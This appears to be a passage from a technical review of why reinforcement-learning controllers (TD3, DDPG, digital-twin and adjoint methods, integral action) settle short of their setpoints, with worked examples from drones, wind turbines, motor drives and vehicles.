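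The slope at 0.1 is −1.4, so an actor that starts there moves toward the low peak. If each update moves its output by a tenth of the slope, it goes to −0.04, then −0.15, and eventually −0.6. The slope at 0.2 is 4, so an actor that starts there moves to 0.6, then 0.68, and ends at the high peak. A small difference in the starting weights can therefore separate a good run from a bad one. If the starting outputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, about 59 percent of them lead to the low peak. This could produce two groups of rewards like those Gu and colleagues observed.

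Exploration noise does little to help the controller cross the valley. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so crossing from a control near −0.6 would take a deviation of nearly eight standard deviations. The chance of that is about 1 in 200 trillion per step.

Even a successful crossing would not move the actor directly. TD3 computes the slope at the actor's own output, not at the noisy control the system received, so the new record can only change the critic. In this example, the critic's value for 0.7 is already twice its value for −0.6, but the actor does not move because the slope at its output is zero.

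Jain and colleagues found this kind of failure in a cart-and-pendulum balancing task that they had modified so that only controls in certain ranges had any effect. The critic's estimates then had several peaks, and a TD3 actor stopped at one of the lower ones. To test whether the critic caused this, they trained an agent with three actors until it performed well, then removed two of them. The remaining actor performed much worse with the same critic, so the critic's estimates were good enough, but the single actor could not find their maximum.

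Their remedy flattens the part of the curve that the actor should leave behind. If $u^\dagger$ is a control already found, an additional actor climbs

$$\Psi(u) = \max\{\,Q(u),\;Q(u^\dagger)\,\}$$

instead of $Q$. In the example above, with $u^\dagger=-0.6$, every estimate below 0.5 rises to 0.5. The low peak disappears, and only the high peak stands out, between 0.35 and 1. A flat region has no slope to follow, so Jain and colleagues trained another network to approximate $\Psi$ more smoothly, which can give the actor some slope towards the remaining peak.

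These experiments partly support Gu and colleagues' explanation. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes inefficient exploration as a known weakness of deterministic policies. But a stochastic policy doesn't fully solve the problem. On the modified tasks, SAC did better than TD3 but worse than TD3 with the additional actors, and Jain and colleagues found that SAC's whole distribution of controls could get stuck around a poor choice. They also found that periodically resetting the networks didn't improve TD3 in a grid-world task.

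In the ordinary pendulum task, the critic had a single peak and one actor was enough. So only some tasks produce several peaks, and Gu and colleagues didn't plot the critic to check whether the Industrial Benchmark is one of them. They also don't report the strength of their exploration noise.

### What could have kept the output at 100

The benchmark's limits suggest another explanation, which doesn't need two peaks. When the output is at 100, it cannot rise further, so every velocity control from 0 to 1 has the same effect and the true value is flat over that half of the range. An actor that outputs +1 has no slope to follow there, even though any negative control would be better.

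The slope isn't zero while the output rises from 70 to 100. A slightly weaker push would keep the output near 70 for longer and lower the cost, so training could in principle correct the policy from those states. But a *saturated* actor may hardly respond. Actors usually pass their output through a function such as the hyperbolic tangent to keep it between −1 and 1, and this function is almost flat near its ends. When the actor's output is 0.999, the function's slope is 0.002, so only 0.2 percent of the critic's signal reaches the weights behind it.

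Liu, Guo and Gill (2026), in *A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*, used a different actor-critic algorithm to turn a simulated spacecraft to a desired orientation with torques of at most 0.5 newton-metres. In all four versions they tried, the torques stayed close to the limit and the controller failed. Plots of the actor's loss showed a valley that was steep in one direction and nearly flat in another. Liu and colleagues conclude that the updates pushed the actor to the limits, where the slope was too weak to bring it back. The spacecraft lost control instead of settling at an offset, so this is evidence about saturation, not a second example of the failure at 100.

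Liu and colleagues made training more stable in the last two versions, and in one of them also used the kind of smoothing noise that TD3 adds to its targets. The critic's error fell in both, but the controller still failed. A critic can predict values well on average and still give the actor a poor direction. *How to Learn a Useful Critic?* (2020) explains that algorithms of this kind usually train the critic to reduce the error in its values, whereas the actor uses the slope of those values with respect to the control.

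On the Industrial Benchmark, the relevant difference in value would have been tiny. Consider a policy that always pushes upwards, with the output at 100 and a discount factor of 0.99. Counting only the tracking error, the value of continuing is −9/0.01 = −900. A single control of −1 would lower the output to 99 and reduce the penalty from 9 to 8.41 for one step, before the policy pushed the output back up. The critic would have to detect an improvement of 0.59 in a total of 900. (Gu and colleagues rescaled the rewards before training, which changes these numbers but doesn't make the effect of a single control any larger relative to differences between rewards.)

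The data may have made this harder. Gu and colleagues intended the 10,000 random steps to cover a wide range of situations, but after 200 such steps the output is typically only about 8 units from where it started. If the training episodes began at 50 and lasted 200 steps, like the evaluation, then on average fewer than one of the 50 random episodes would have reached 70.

In that case the critic first learned almost entirely from outputs below the setpoint, where a higher output is always better. It could have extrapolated this pattern and led the actor to always push the output up. The output would then have stayed at 100 for three-quarters of each later episode, so the replay buffer would have filled with records from the limit, with few examples of holding 70.

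Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019) showed in *The problem with DDPG* that DDPG's training can reach a fixed point with a poor solution, even on a very simple control problem. Their analysis covers *sparse* rewards, which are zero in most situations. Gu and colleagues penalised the tracking error at every step, so it doesn't directly apply to the failed TD3 run.

Several of these mechanisms may have acted together, or none of them. To tell them apart, one could plot the critic's estimate against the velocity control with the output at 100. A high estimate for negative controls would suggest a problem in the actor, while a flat or misleading curve would suggest one in the critic. Adding training episodes that start near 70 would then test whether missing data was the cause.

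### Why a proof of convergence doesn't rule this out

For one important class of problems, following the slope does lead to the best policy. Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, studied systems of the form

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t, \qquad u_t = -K x_t,$$

with a cost that is quadratic in the state and the control. The matrices $A$ and $B$ describe the system, and training adjusts the matrix $K$. Even here the cost is not a simple bowl. Fazel and colleagues construct an example in which two controllers have finite costs, but the controller halfway between them has an infinite cost because it makes the system unstable.

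They prove that the total cost $C(K)$ nevertheless satisfies

$$C(K) - C(K^*) \;\le\; \lambda\,\lVert \nabla C(K)\rVert^2,$$

where $K^*$ is the best controller and $\lambda$ is a constant that depends on the problem. If the slope $\nabla C(K)$ is zero, the right-hand side is zero, so the cost must already be the lowest possible. There are no poor local minima. The two-peaked critic violates the corresponding inequality, because at $u=-0.6$ the slope is zero while the estimate is 0.5 below its maximum.

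The result also holds for a model-free method that makes many small random changes to $K$, runs the system with each changed controller, and estimates the slope from the resulting costs. With enough sufficiently long runs, the method comes as close as desired to the lowest cost with high probability. Fazel and colleagues prove that the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the relevant properties of the problem.

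The proof depends on conditions that the TD3 experiment does not meet:

- The system must be linear and the cost quadratic. The benchmark's output stops at 100, and its consumption grows exponentially.
- The controller must see the full state. The benchmark's full state has 20 variables, of which 6 are visible at any moment, although a controller can infer something about the rest from past observations.
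- The controller must be a matrix multiplied by the state. TD3 trains a neural network.
- Training must start from a controller with a finite total cost, and the starting states must vary in every direction. TD3 starts from random weights.
- The slope estimate must come from the measured cost of whole runs. TD3 takes it from a learned critic.

*Policy Gradient Converges to the Globally Optimal Policy for Nearly Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2023) extends the guarantee to nearly linear systems. A hard limit on the output is far from linear, at least for a controller that reaches it.

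The theorem is also of limited use for understanding offsets. In the problem that Fazel and colleagues studied, the target is zero and holding it takes no control, so any controller of the form $u=-Kx$ that keeps the system stable will eventually bring it to zero. The proof rules out values of $K$ that make the approach slow or wasteful, but no stabilizing $K$ could produce an offset in this problem.

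### A flight controller with a different fault

A learned controller can also settle away from its target because its output doesn't balance the forces at that target. *Lyapunov Function-guided Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (2025) analyses a controller that tracks an aircraft's angle of attack, the angle between its body and the oncoming air. The tracking error can converge to a non-zero value, which the paper attributes to the controller not accurately cancelling the vehicle's internal dynamics, the way the angle would change by itself.

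If the cancellation is imperfect, the angle is still changing when the error reaches zero, so the controller does not supply the holding control at the target.

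## A flapping-wing drone: standing still in the wrong place, and learning with a physical model

A hovering drone must keep producing lift equal to its weight, so its controller has to supply a holding control the whole time it hovers. In *Reinforcement Twinning for Hybrid Control of Flapping-Wing Drones*, Poletti, Schena and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for a simulated drone modelled on a hummingbird. The drone weighs 3 grams and beats its 5 cm wings 20 times a second. It has to climb 1 metre from rest and stop there within 1.5 seconds, or 30 wing beats.

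Poletti and colleagues compared controllers that learned by trial and error, controllers that learned from a physical model of the drone, and a combination of the two. Their cost function penalises both distance from the target and speed. With the wrong weights, such a function can leave a drone hovering near its starting point, because a drone that doesn't move gets no speed penalty.

### A cost with two parts

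The simulation follows the drone's height, its horizontal position and its pitch (how far the body tips forwards or backwards). After each beat the controller receives the average errors over that beat. It then sets how widely the wings swing, the tilt of the plane they swing in, and the centre of the swing. For the height alone, the cost of beat $k$ is

$$c_k = (z_k-1)^2 + \eta\, v_k^2\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{2(z_k-1)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

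where $z$ is the height in metres, $v$ is the vertical speed and $\eta$ is the weight on speed. The exponential is a Gaussian factor, which equals 1 at the target and is almost zero far away, so speed counts only near the target. The width $\sigma$ sets how near. Horizontal position and pitch add similar terms.

The cost function has no effort penalty, so hovering at the target has zero cost. The trade-off that made the cruise controller stop short of its target is therefore absent.

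Leaving out the Gaussian factor shows why it matters. Poletti and colleagues don't publish $\eta$ or $\sigma$, so the numbers below are illustrative and don't reconstruct their experiment. The example covers only vertical motion and assumes that the drone can change speed instantly.

A drone that hovers at its starting point has an error of 1 metre on all 30 beats and a speed of zero, so its total cost is 30. A drone that climbs steadily at 0.67 m/s reaches the target at the end of the flight. Its squared position errors add up to 10.0 and its squared speeds to 13.3, so its total cost is $10 + 13.3\,\eta$. Hovering therefore has a lower cost than this climb when $\eta$ is above 1.5.

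A partial climb is cheaper than either. With $T = 1.5$ seconds, the path with the lowest cost is

$$z(t) = 1 - \frac{\cosh\bigl((T-t)/\sqrt{\eta}\bigr)}{\cosh\bigl(T/\sqrt{\eta}\bigr)}.$$

On this path the drone starts fast, slows down and comes to rest at the end of the flight, below the target:

| Speed weight $\eta$ | Cost of staying put | Cost of the steady climb | Cost of the cheapest path | Final height on the cheapest path |
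| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 30 | 11.3 | 6.3 | 0.98 m |
| 0.5 | 30 | 16.7 | 13.7 | 0.76 m |
| 1.5 | 30 | 30.0 | 20.6 | 0.46 m |
| 5 | 30 | 76.7 | 26.2 | 0.19 m |
| 10 | 30 | 143.3 | 27.9 | 0.10 m |

At $\eta = 10$, the best possible controller makes the drone rise 10 cm and stop. The speed part of the cost is small, and the position part is close to what it would be if the drone had never moved. This controller minimises the whole cost function, although someone watching might conclude that it had learned to minimise only the speed part.

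The short flight causes this offset. No resting point has a lower penalty than the target, but climbing the last half metre incurs an immediate penalty for speed and leaves the drone little time to benefit from the better position. If the flight lasted 3 seconds, the offset at $\eta = 1.5$ would shrink from 54 cm to 17 cm.

The Gaussian factor nearly removes the speed penalty for most of the climb. If $\sigma$ were 0.3 m, the factor would cut the speed penalty half a metre from the target to 0.4 percent of its full value. The steady climb would then have a total penalty of about $10 + 2.5\,\eta$, and standing still would have a lower one only if $\eta$ were above 8. So the factor makes the problem much less likely but doesn't rule it out.

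Standing still is not a local minimum in this simplified problem, because climbing a little always lowers the cost. The simulated drone is harder to control because flapping more widely also affects its horizontal motion and pitch. A controller has to learn to coordinate all three angles before a stronger wing beat reliably lowers the cost.

### Computing the slope from a model

The model-free algorithm in these experiments was DDPG, the predecessor of TD3. Like TD3, it follows the slope of a learned critic. The model-based controller computes its slope from equations of motion with the *adjoint method*.

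Suppose the equations give the next state as $x_{k+1} = F(x_k, u_k)$, and each step costs $L(x_k, u_k)$. Let $p_k$ be the change in all present and future costs from a small change in $x_k$. This quantity is the *adjoint*. The method first runs the system forwards to the end and records the states and controls. It then works backwards, because the effect of a change at one step depends on its effect at the next:

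$$p_k = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_k} + p_{k+1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_k} + \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_k} + p_{k+1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial u_k}\right)\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial x_k}$$

The first term is the immediate effect on the cost, and the second is the effect through the next state. The last term appears because the controller $\pi$ reacts to the changed state. Once the backward pass is complete, the slope of the total cost with respect to the controller's weights $\phi$ is

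$$\nabla_\phi J = \sum_k \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_k} + p_{k+1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial u_k}\right)\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial \phi}.$$

A small example shows how the backward pass works. A cart starts at position 0 and moves by $u$ at each step, and the cost after each of three steps is its squared distance from a target at 1. The current plan sets all three controls to zero. Moving the cart slightly towards the target lowers the cost of a single step at a rate of 2, so the adjoint after the third step is −2. It is −4 after the second step, because the change also affects the third, and −6 after the first. These are also the slopes of the total cost with respect to the third, second and first controls. The first control has the largest effect because it changes the cart's position at all three steps.

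The drone's controller has 21 adjustable numbers. Eighteen multiply the six position and velocity errors, and the other three are constants that let the controller produce a non-zero output at zero error, which hovering requires. Changing each number slightly and flying again would take 21 extra flights per update, whereas the adjoint method needs one forward run and one backward run. The adjoint method would save far more runs with a neural network.

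### A twin and a referee

The adjoint method needs equations, which Poletti and colleagues assumed the learner didn't have. A detailed simulator that calculates the air forces throughout each wing beat stood in for the real drone. The learner built a simpler model, called a *digital twin*, and kept adjusting it to match the drone's recorded flights.

The twin averages the forces over each wingbeat and approximates them with a polynomial in the three wing angles and the drone's velocities. Poletti and colleagues fitted five versions to 20 flights with random controls and tested them on 80 more. A version with 39 coefficients predicted both positions and the pitch with correlations above 0.99. Using up to 81 coefficients did not improve the predictions significantly.

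Training then repeats the following steps after each flight:

1. DDPG updates its critic and its controller 30 times each from the stored experience.
2. The program replays five recorded flights in the twin, using the same controls, and compares the twin's path with the recorded one. A backward pass shows how to change the coefficients to reduce the squared difference. It makes 50 such adjustments.
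3. The model-based controller flies the twin, and the adjoint method improves it in 30 steps.
4. A set of rules, the *referee*, decides which controller flies the drone next.

The referee first checks whether the twin is reliable. It smooths both the drone's actual cost and the twin's cost over time, then divides the change in the drone's cost between successive flights by the change in the twin's. A negative ratio means that performance improved in the twin but worsened in the drone, or the reverse. If the ratio stays outside the range from 0 to 40 for more than two flights, the model-free controller takes over and the program pauses model-based training. The upper limit is high, so the test mainly checks whether the two costs move in the same direction.

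If the twin passes, the referee flies both controllers in it and switches to whichever has done better for about five flights in a row. It can also copy the active controller's weights into the idle one when the idle controller has fallen far behind, or when the idle controller's weights have changed by less than 5 percent per update over several flights. Poletti and colleagues treat such small changes as a sign of a local minimum, but a controller that has already found a good solution also stops changing, and the rule does not distinguish between the two cases.

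### Three starting points for the twin

Poletti and colleagues ran each method 25 times, with 250 flights per run, and started the twin in three different ways. They plot the total rewards without giving final values, so the results are rankings:

| Twin at the start | Model-free alone | Model-based alone | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted to earlier flights | Slower, lower mean reward, wider spread | Not reported | Fast, highest reward, very small spread |
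| Random coefficients | Second | Slowest, lowest mean reward, widest spread | Highest; passed model-free around flight 30 |
| Fitted to a different drone | Not reported | Not reported | Recovered quickly, small spread |

With a good twin, the model-based controller took over after the first few flights. The model-free controller improved sharply at flight 9, when the referee copied the model-based controller's weights into it. Poletti and colleagues say the model-based controller met no problematic local minima in this case and didn't need the model-free one.

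When the twin started with random coefficients, a controller that relied only on it did worse than plain DDPG. It kept finding changes that worked in the twin but failed on the drone. The combined method let DDPG fly the drone until the twin had improved. Over the first 50 flights, the twin's prediction error fell by a factor of about 1,000. As the drone flew better, it entered situations that the twin hadn't yet learned, and control returned to DDPG for a while.

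The twin became more reliable over time when the program kept the five most varied recorded flights. Keeping the five closest to the target path made the twin fit those flights too closely and become unreliable more often, although the combined method still beat DDPG.

In the last test, either the drone was 33 percent heavier than the one used to fit the twin, or its centre of pressure had moved by 3 mm. The combined method corrected the twin and learned to climb and hover in both cases. The heavier drone slightly overshot the target. Poletti and colleagues suggest fixing this with different reward weights.

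All the controllers had the same form and the same reward function. DDPG's lower average reward in the first two tests therefore means that the learning, rather than the reward function, kept some of its runs from finding a better available controller.

Poletti and colleagues don't report where the model-free drones came to rest, so we don't know whether those runs ended in an offset. The total reward doesn't settle this, because it covers the whole flight and a slow climb, a tilted body or a sideways drift would lower it too. They say model-free methods in general are weak because a large, nonlinear space of controllers is difficult to search. They also observed the critic overestimating values early in training. TD3 was designed to reduce this error, so it might have done better.

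### A wind turbine that runs too slowly

An earlier version of the method did produce an offset, even though it used a model. In *Reinforcement Twinning*, Schena, Marques and colleagues (2023) used it to control a simulated 5-megawatt wind turbine. The cost function had one term for errors in generator speed and another for errors in power. The trained controller kept the power very close to its target but held the speed about 8 radians per second too low, which is 6 to 7 percent of the rated speed of about 123 radians per second.

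Like the drone in the illustration, the turbine met one part of its cost but not the other. Schena and colleagues suggest that weighting the two parts differently could change the balance. They also tested the controllers in 100 simulations with new wind conditions. The costs clustered around several values, from which they infer that there is at least one local minimum. The model-based and model-free controllers had learned essentially the same control law, so the lack of a model cannot explain the offset.

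The published form of the controller suggests another cause. It sets the generator's torque to

$$\tau = \tfrac12\,\tau_{\max}\bigl[\tanh(w_1 e_1 + w_2 e_2) + 1\bigr],$$

where $e_1$ is the speed error and $e_2$ is that error summed over the last turn of the rotor. If the turbine runs steadily at its rated speed, both errors are zero and the torque is half its maximum, about 21,500 newton-metres. Producing 5 megawatts at that speed takes about 40,600. No choice of $w_1$ and $w_2$ can hold both targets in a steady wind.

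The learned turbine controller raises the torque when the generator is too slow, so it gets enough torque by keeping the generator permanently below its target speed. Schena and colleagues note that hovering takes continuous effort even at zero error, so they gave their drone controller constant terms to supply it. The turbine controller has no such terms, and adding one would be a simple way to test how much of the offset their absence explains.

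The drone had to fly 5 metres sideways and 5 metres up through gusts. Over five runs, the model-free controller ended at 20 percent of the initial cost on average, and the model-based one at 42 percent. By then the digital twin's prediction error had fallen to about 3 percent of its initial value, so a poor twin is unlikely to explain the model-based controller's smaller improvement.

The five model-based costs differed by only about 0.1 percentage points, but all were well above the model-free average. The runs may have ended in the same local minimum, or they may have stopped early, since each had only 100 adjoint updates.

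### PEARL: differentiating through known equations

If the designer already has the equations of motion, the learner doesn't need to build a twin. *Physics-enhanced reinforcement learning for real-time optimal control of dynamical systems* (Tomasetto, Botteghi and colleagues, 2026) introduced PEARL, which computes adjoints directly through a simulator. The simulator must be differentiable, meaning software can calculate how each output changes with each input.

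The first task is a pursuit in a flowing liquid. Two swirls sit side by side in a rectangle 2 units long and 1 unit high, and a particle called the leader drifts with the current. A second particle, the follower, also drifts but can add a velocity of up to 0.2 in each direction to catch the leader. The current reaches about 0.47 in places, so the follower cannot simply head straight for the leader. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps.

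A backward pass over so many steps is unstable because the adjoint method multiplies together the derivatives from successive steps. If a small change in position grew by 10 percent per step, it would grow about fivefold over 16 steps and by a factor of about $10^{41}$ over 1,000. If it shrank at each step, the signal from later costs would disappear.

Tomasetto and colleagues compared several ways to handle this:

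- *Backpropagation through time* (BPTT) makes the full backward pass. Its slopes exploded and it performed poorly.
- *Truncated BPTT* cuts the episode into windows of 16 steps and ignores what happens after each window. It did better than BPTT but learned short-sighted policies.
- *SHAC*, the short-horizon actor-critic algorithm, adds a critic's estimate of the costs that come after the window.
- *PEARL* trains a network to predict the adjoint at the end of the window, which is the slope of the later costs rather than their size. It trains this network on targets calculated from the adjoint equation.

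PEARL's network predicts the slope because the controller's update uses it, and even an accurate critic can get it wrong.

The comparison also included TD3 and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a model-free algorithm that draws its controls at random from a learned distribution. All methods used the same network design. With a *dense* reward, which penalised the squared distance to the leader at every step, TD3 and PPO did reasonably well, but PEARL scored highest. With a *sparse* reward, which gave a bonus of up to 100 only when the follower was close to the leader, neither TD3 nor PPO learned an acceptable policy. PEARL again scored highest, with a larger lead over SHAC than with the dense reward.

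Both rewards included a small effort penalty, so under the sparse reward a controller can also improve its score by pushing less, without getting closer to the leader. The bonus is $100\,e^{-100d^2}$ at distance $d$, which is about a billionth of a point at half a unit from the leader. A follower that rarely gets close would learn mostly that pushing lowers its score, and would tend to stop pushing. Tomasetto and colleagues don't report whether this happened to TD3. Exact derivatives of the bonus are also nearly zero at that distance, so PEARL must have benefited from episodes in which the follower came close to the leader.

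In the second task, the follower is a cloud described by a density, and the controller steers it with a velocity field spread over the whole flow. This gives the controller far more quantities to observe and adjust. Tomasetto and colleagues report that PEARL outperformed the other methods across their experiments.

These results show that physical derivatives can make learning faster and more reliable, but they provide little evidence about offsets. A follower that has caught the leader drifts along with it and, like the cart at its setpoint, needs no control to stay there, so an effort penalty does not favor stopping short.

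### A perfect model that stays behind a wall

In *model predictive control*, the controller uses a model to plan a short sequence of controls, applies the first one, observes the result and plans again. A grid example shows how such a controller can settle away from its target even when its model is exact and every plan is the best for its horizon.

A robot stands at (0, 0) and its target is at (3, 0). A wall blocks the squares at x = 1 from y = −3 to y = 3. At each step the robot can stay or move one square up, down, left or right, and its penalty is its squared distance from the target afterward.

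Staying put costs 9 per step. The way around the wall takes 11 moves and first leads away from the target. These moves cost 10, 13, 18, 25, 20, 17, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0, for a total of 121. The robot then rests at the target at zero cost, so the detour is better over unlimited time.

A controller that plans five steps ahead compares a total penalty of 45 for staying with 86 for the first five moves of the detour, so it stays. At the next step it faces the same choice and stays again. The detour has the lower total penalty only once the horizon reaches 14 steps, when the total for staying is 126. The short horizon works like the low discount factor in Grüne and Krügel's example, where the system stayed near the worse of two resting points.

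A value function can supply the missing information, which is the future cost from each square. The controller adds this to the cost of its plan. The future cost is 121 from the starting square and 35 from the square where the first five moves end. Staying for five steps then has a total cost of $45 + 121 = 166$, and starting the detour has a total cost of $86 + 35 = 121$, so the robot starts the detour. SHAC and PEARL use a value function in a similar way to correct for their 16-step windows.

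The robot could learn the value function from experience. Suppose it plans one step ahead and starts with an estimate of zero for every square. Staying has an estimated penalty of 9 and moving up 10, so the robot stays and raises the estimate for its square to 9. Staying now has an estimated penalty of 18, so the robot moves up. As it revisits the squares behind the wall, their estimates rise until the route around the wall has the lower estimated penalty.

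Errors in the estimates can make the robot stand still in the wrong place again. With correct values and one-step planning, the penalty is 130 for staying and 121 for moving up. If the estimate for the starting square is too low by more than 9, the robot stays where it is.

A longer horizon doesn't help if the planner improves its plans only through small changes. Over 20 steps, staying has a total cost of 180 and the detour has 121, but moving up one square and coming straight back has 181. Every small departure from staying raises the cost, so staying is a local minimum even with an exact model. To find the detour, the planner has to try a very different plan, for example by starting its search from several routes.

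## Motor drives, power converters and vehicles: removing the offset with integral action

The wind turbine in the previous section probably ran too slowly in part because its controller had no constant term to supply torque at zero error. Adding a constant fixes this only if the required torque never changes. On a power grid, the load changes whenever someone switches on an appliance, and the controller may have no way to measure it. Classical controllers handle unknown loads by accumulating past error, and researchers have added this ability to learned controllers. Some researchers have instead changed the cost function, which helps with a different set of offsets.

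### Why a controller without memory leaves an offset

Take the plant

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + u + d,$$

where $d$ is a constant disturbance, such as a headwind that slows a car. The simplest feedback controller is $u = K(s-x)$, which pushes in proportion to the error. Without a disturbance, the system rests where $x = K(s-x)$, so

$$x = \frac{K s}{1+K}.$$

For $K=9$, the system settles at $0.9\,s$. The controller acts only when there is an error, so some error has to remain to hold the system at that value. Raising $K$ to 99 brings the system to $0.99\,s$ but also multiplies any measurement noise by 99.

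Adding the holding control as a constant, $u = s + K(s-x)$, removes the offset when $d=0$. With a disturbance, the system rests at $s + d/(1+K)$, which is 0.95 for $s=1$, $K=9$ and a headwind of $d=-0.5$.

A neural policy whose only input is $x$ has the same limitation, like the heater controller in the first section that measured only the room temperature. The policy can learn the holding control for a fixed load, but not for a load that varies and isn't in its input. Here the holding control is $s-d$, which is 1 without wind and 1.5 with the headwind, but the policy can output only one value at the setpoint.

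Integral action adds a term that accumulates the error:

$$u = K(s-x) + K_I\int (s-x)\,dt$$

As long as an error remains, the integral keeps changing, and so does the control. The system can therefore come to rest only at $x=s$. At that point the integral term supplies the whole holding control $s-d$, without a measurement of $d$. With $K = K_I = 9$, the slower-decaying part of the error shrinks by about 63 percent per unit of time.

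A learned controller can also calculate the disturbance from recent measurements and controls, since $d = dx/dt + x - u$. But the network has to learn this calculation accurately, and any error in its estimate of $d$ causes an offset.

### An integrator on the actor's output

Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022), in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, introduced an integrator that works with any actor-critic algorithm. They gave the actor two outputs for each control. The first goes straight to the plant, and the second goes into a running sum:

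$$u_k = u^{P}_k + T_I\sum_{i=0}^{k} u^{I}_i$$

The factor $T_I$ sets how fast the sum grows. The learning algorithm can treat the sum as part of the plant, so the algorithm needs no other changes. Weber and colleagues used DDPG but expected the method to work with TD3 as well.

This integrator adds up a network output instead of the measured error, so it doesn't have the classical guarantee. The system can rest only where the second output is zero, but a slightly inaccurate network may output zero at a small non-zero error. The network's task is still easier than before, because it has to learn that the second output should be zero at the target instead of a separate holding control for every load.

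To encourage this division of labour, Weber and colleagues added a penalty on both outputs to the reward:

$$r^{q} = -\kappa_q\,\frac{1-\gamma}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sqrt{|u^{q}_i|}, \qquad q\in\{P, I\},$$

where $m$ is the number of controls and $\kappa_q$ is a weight. In a classical PI controller, which responds to the current and the accumulated error, the accumulated part supplies all the control once the system has settled. The penalty pushes the learned controller towards the same arrangement. During training the weights shrink to zero, so the final reward contains no effort penalty that could make the controller stop short, as the cruise controller did.

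They tested the method on two simulated electrical systems. The first was an inverter, which turns direct current from a battery or solar panels into alternating current. It had to supply a steady 120 volts to a load whose resistance varied unpredictably between 14 and 200 ohms. The controller received the last five voltage measurements but not the resistance. In the second system, the controller had to bring the currents in an electric motor to a series of targets. For each system, they trained 550 agents with the integrator and 550 without it.

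The table gives the steady-state error of the best agent of each kind, averaged over 20 constant loads or targets. The measure is the mean square root of the error, with the error expressed as a fraction of the system's limit.

| System | DDPG | DDPG with integrator | PI controller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inverter | 0.0528 | 0.0273 | 0.0276 |
| Motor | 0.1236 | 0.0473 | 0.0002 |

The integrator cut this measure by 48 percent on the inverter and 62 percent on the motor. The paper reports improvements of 52 and 38 percent, but these figures match the share of the error that remained. The square root in the measure understates the improvement. On the motor, the scores correspond to constant errors of about 1.5 percent of the current limit without the integrator and 0.2 percent with it.

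Even so, the motor's PI controller was far more accurate than either learned controller. Weber and colleagues note that this test had no disturbance and that they had tuned the learning settings only on the inverter, trying more than 12,000 combinations. A second output that reaches zero slightly away from the target would also explain the remaining error.

On the inverter, the best agent with the integrator matched the PI controller in steady state and responded better to sudden load changes. In one load-change test it scored 0.126, against 0.147 for the PI controller and 0.207 for plain DDPG (lower is better). This better response to load changes is the main reason to prefer the agent to a PI controller, which is much easier to build.

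The integrator also slowed learning and made results vary more from run to run, and a few of the inverter agents that used it performed very badly. On the motor, the median agent with the integrator was slightly worse than the median plain DDPG agent, so an engineer who trained only one agent might have seen no benefit.

### When the actuator reaches its limit

Integral action can cause trouble when the actuator can't deliver the output the controller commands. Suppose the heater from the first section has a maximum of 3 kW, and the outdoor temperature drops from 0 °C to −13 °C. The room falls to 17 °C with the heater at full power. The integral keeps growing even though the heater can't supply more heat, and ten hours at three degrees below the setpoint add 30 degree-hours to it.

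When the outdoor temperature returns to 0 °C, the room again needs 2 kW, so the integral has to return to its old value. This requires the room to spend 30 degree-hours above the setpoint, for example 15 hours at 22 °C. Engineers call this problem *integrator windup*.

The usual remedy is to reduce the integral whenever the requested control exceeds the limit. Weber and colleagues subtracted a fraction of the excess from the integral at every step. With their setting of 0.66, a request of 1.3 against a limit of 1 lowers the integral by about 0.2.

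In an underwater-vehicle test with rudder limits and unmodelled dynamics, the classical controller, which used the accumulated error, oscillated with growing amplitude. Agyei and colleagues, who ran the test, attribute this to windup. The four learned controllers stayed stable, although TD3 overshot the target by 46 percent and DDPG by 58 percent.

This is a real advantage for the learned controllers, but the comparison put the classical controller at a disadvantage. As described, the classical controller was a fixed linear rule without anti-windup, which engineers normally add when the actuator is limited. The unmodelled dynamics may also have contributed to the oscillation.

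### Squared error gives a weak signal near the target

An offset can also remain when there is no disturbance and the cost is lowest at the setpoint. Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024), in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, studied this with DDPG in two simulated driving tasks. In the first, a car had to keep a safe distance behind another car driving at constant speed. In the second, it had to move into the next lane and follow the centreline.

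Neither task needs control action at the target, because the car continues at a steady speed or in a straight line. An effort penalty therefore does not favour stopping short of the target. In the car-following task, a numerical optimiser that minimised the same squared cost ended less than a thousandth of a millimetre from the target, whereas DDPG ended 27 cm away, so the offset came from the learning rather than the cost function.

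The size of the penalties helps explain it. In the car-following task, the penalty for a distance error of $e$ metres was $\tfrac13(e/15)^2$ per step. The penalty for a 27 cm error was about 0.0001 per step, compared with 0.037 for the starting error of 5 metres. Over all 600 steps, the 27 cm error would add only 0.065 to a total cost of 9.24. DDPG's total cost was within 1.3 percent of the optimiser's, so it had done well by the measure it was trained on.

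Squaring the error makes the penalty for small errors very small. The slope of $q e^2$ is $2qe$, which shrinks to zero as the system approaches the target, while the slope of $q|e|$ stays at $q$. If $q=1$ and the critic's estimates can separate penalties only to within 0.0001, an error of 0.01 is indistinguishable from zero under the squared penalty, while under the absolute penalty any error above 0.0001 is detectable.

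Engel and Babuška had reported in 2014 that absolute error leaves smaller offsets than squared error, as Wang and colleagues note. Their own results agree:

| Cost function used in training | Final error, car following | Final error, lane change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared | 270 mm | 23 mm |
| Absolute | 2.9 mm | 0.055 mm |
| Squared, plus errors accumulated after a set time | 7.3 mm | 0.18 mm |
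| Squared, plus errors accumulated with increasing weight | 9.2 mm | 0.49 mm |

Absolute error gave the most accurate results in both tasks, but it produced sharp spikes in how quickly the car's acceleration and wheel angle changed. Wang and colleagues had also replaced the squared penalties on control and on its rate of change with absolute ones. A squared penalty is twice as large for one jump of size 2 as for two jumps of size 1. An absolute penalty is the same for both, so the controller gains less by spreading a movement out. Wang and colleagues did not test absolute error together with squared penalties on the control.

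### How absolute error changes the best resting point

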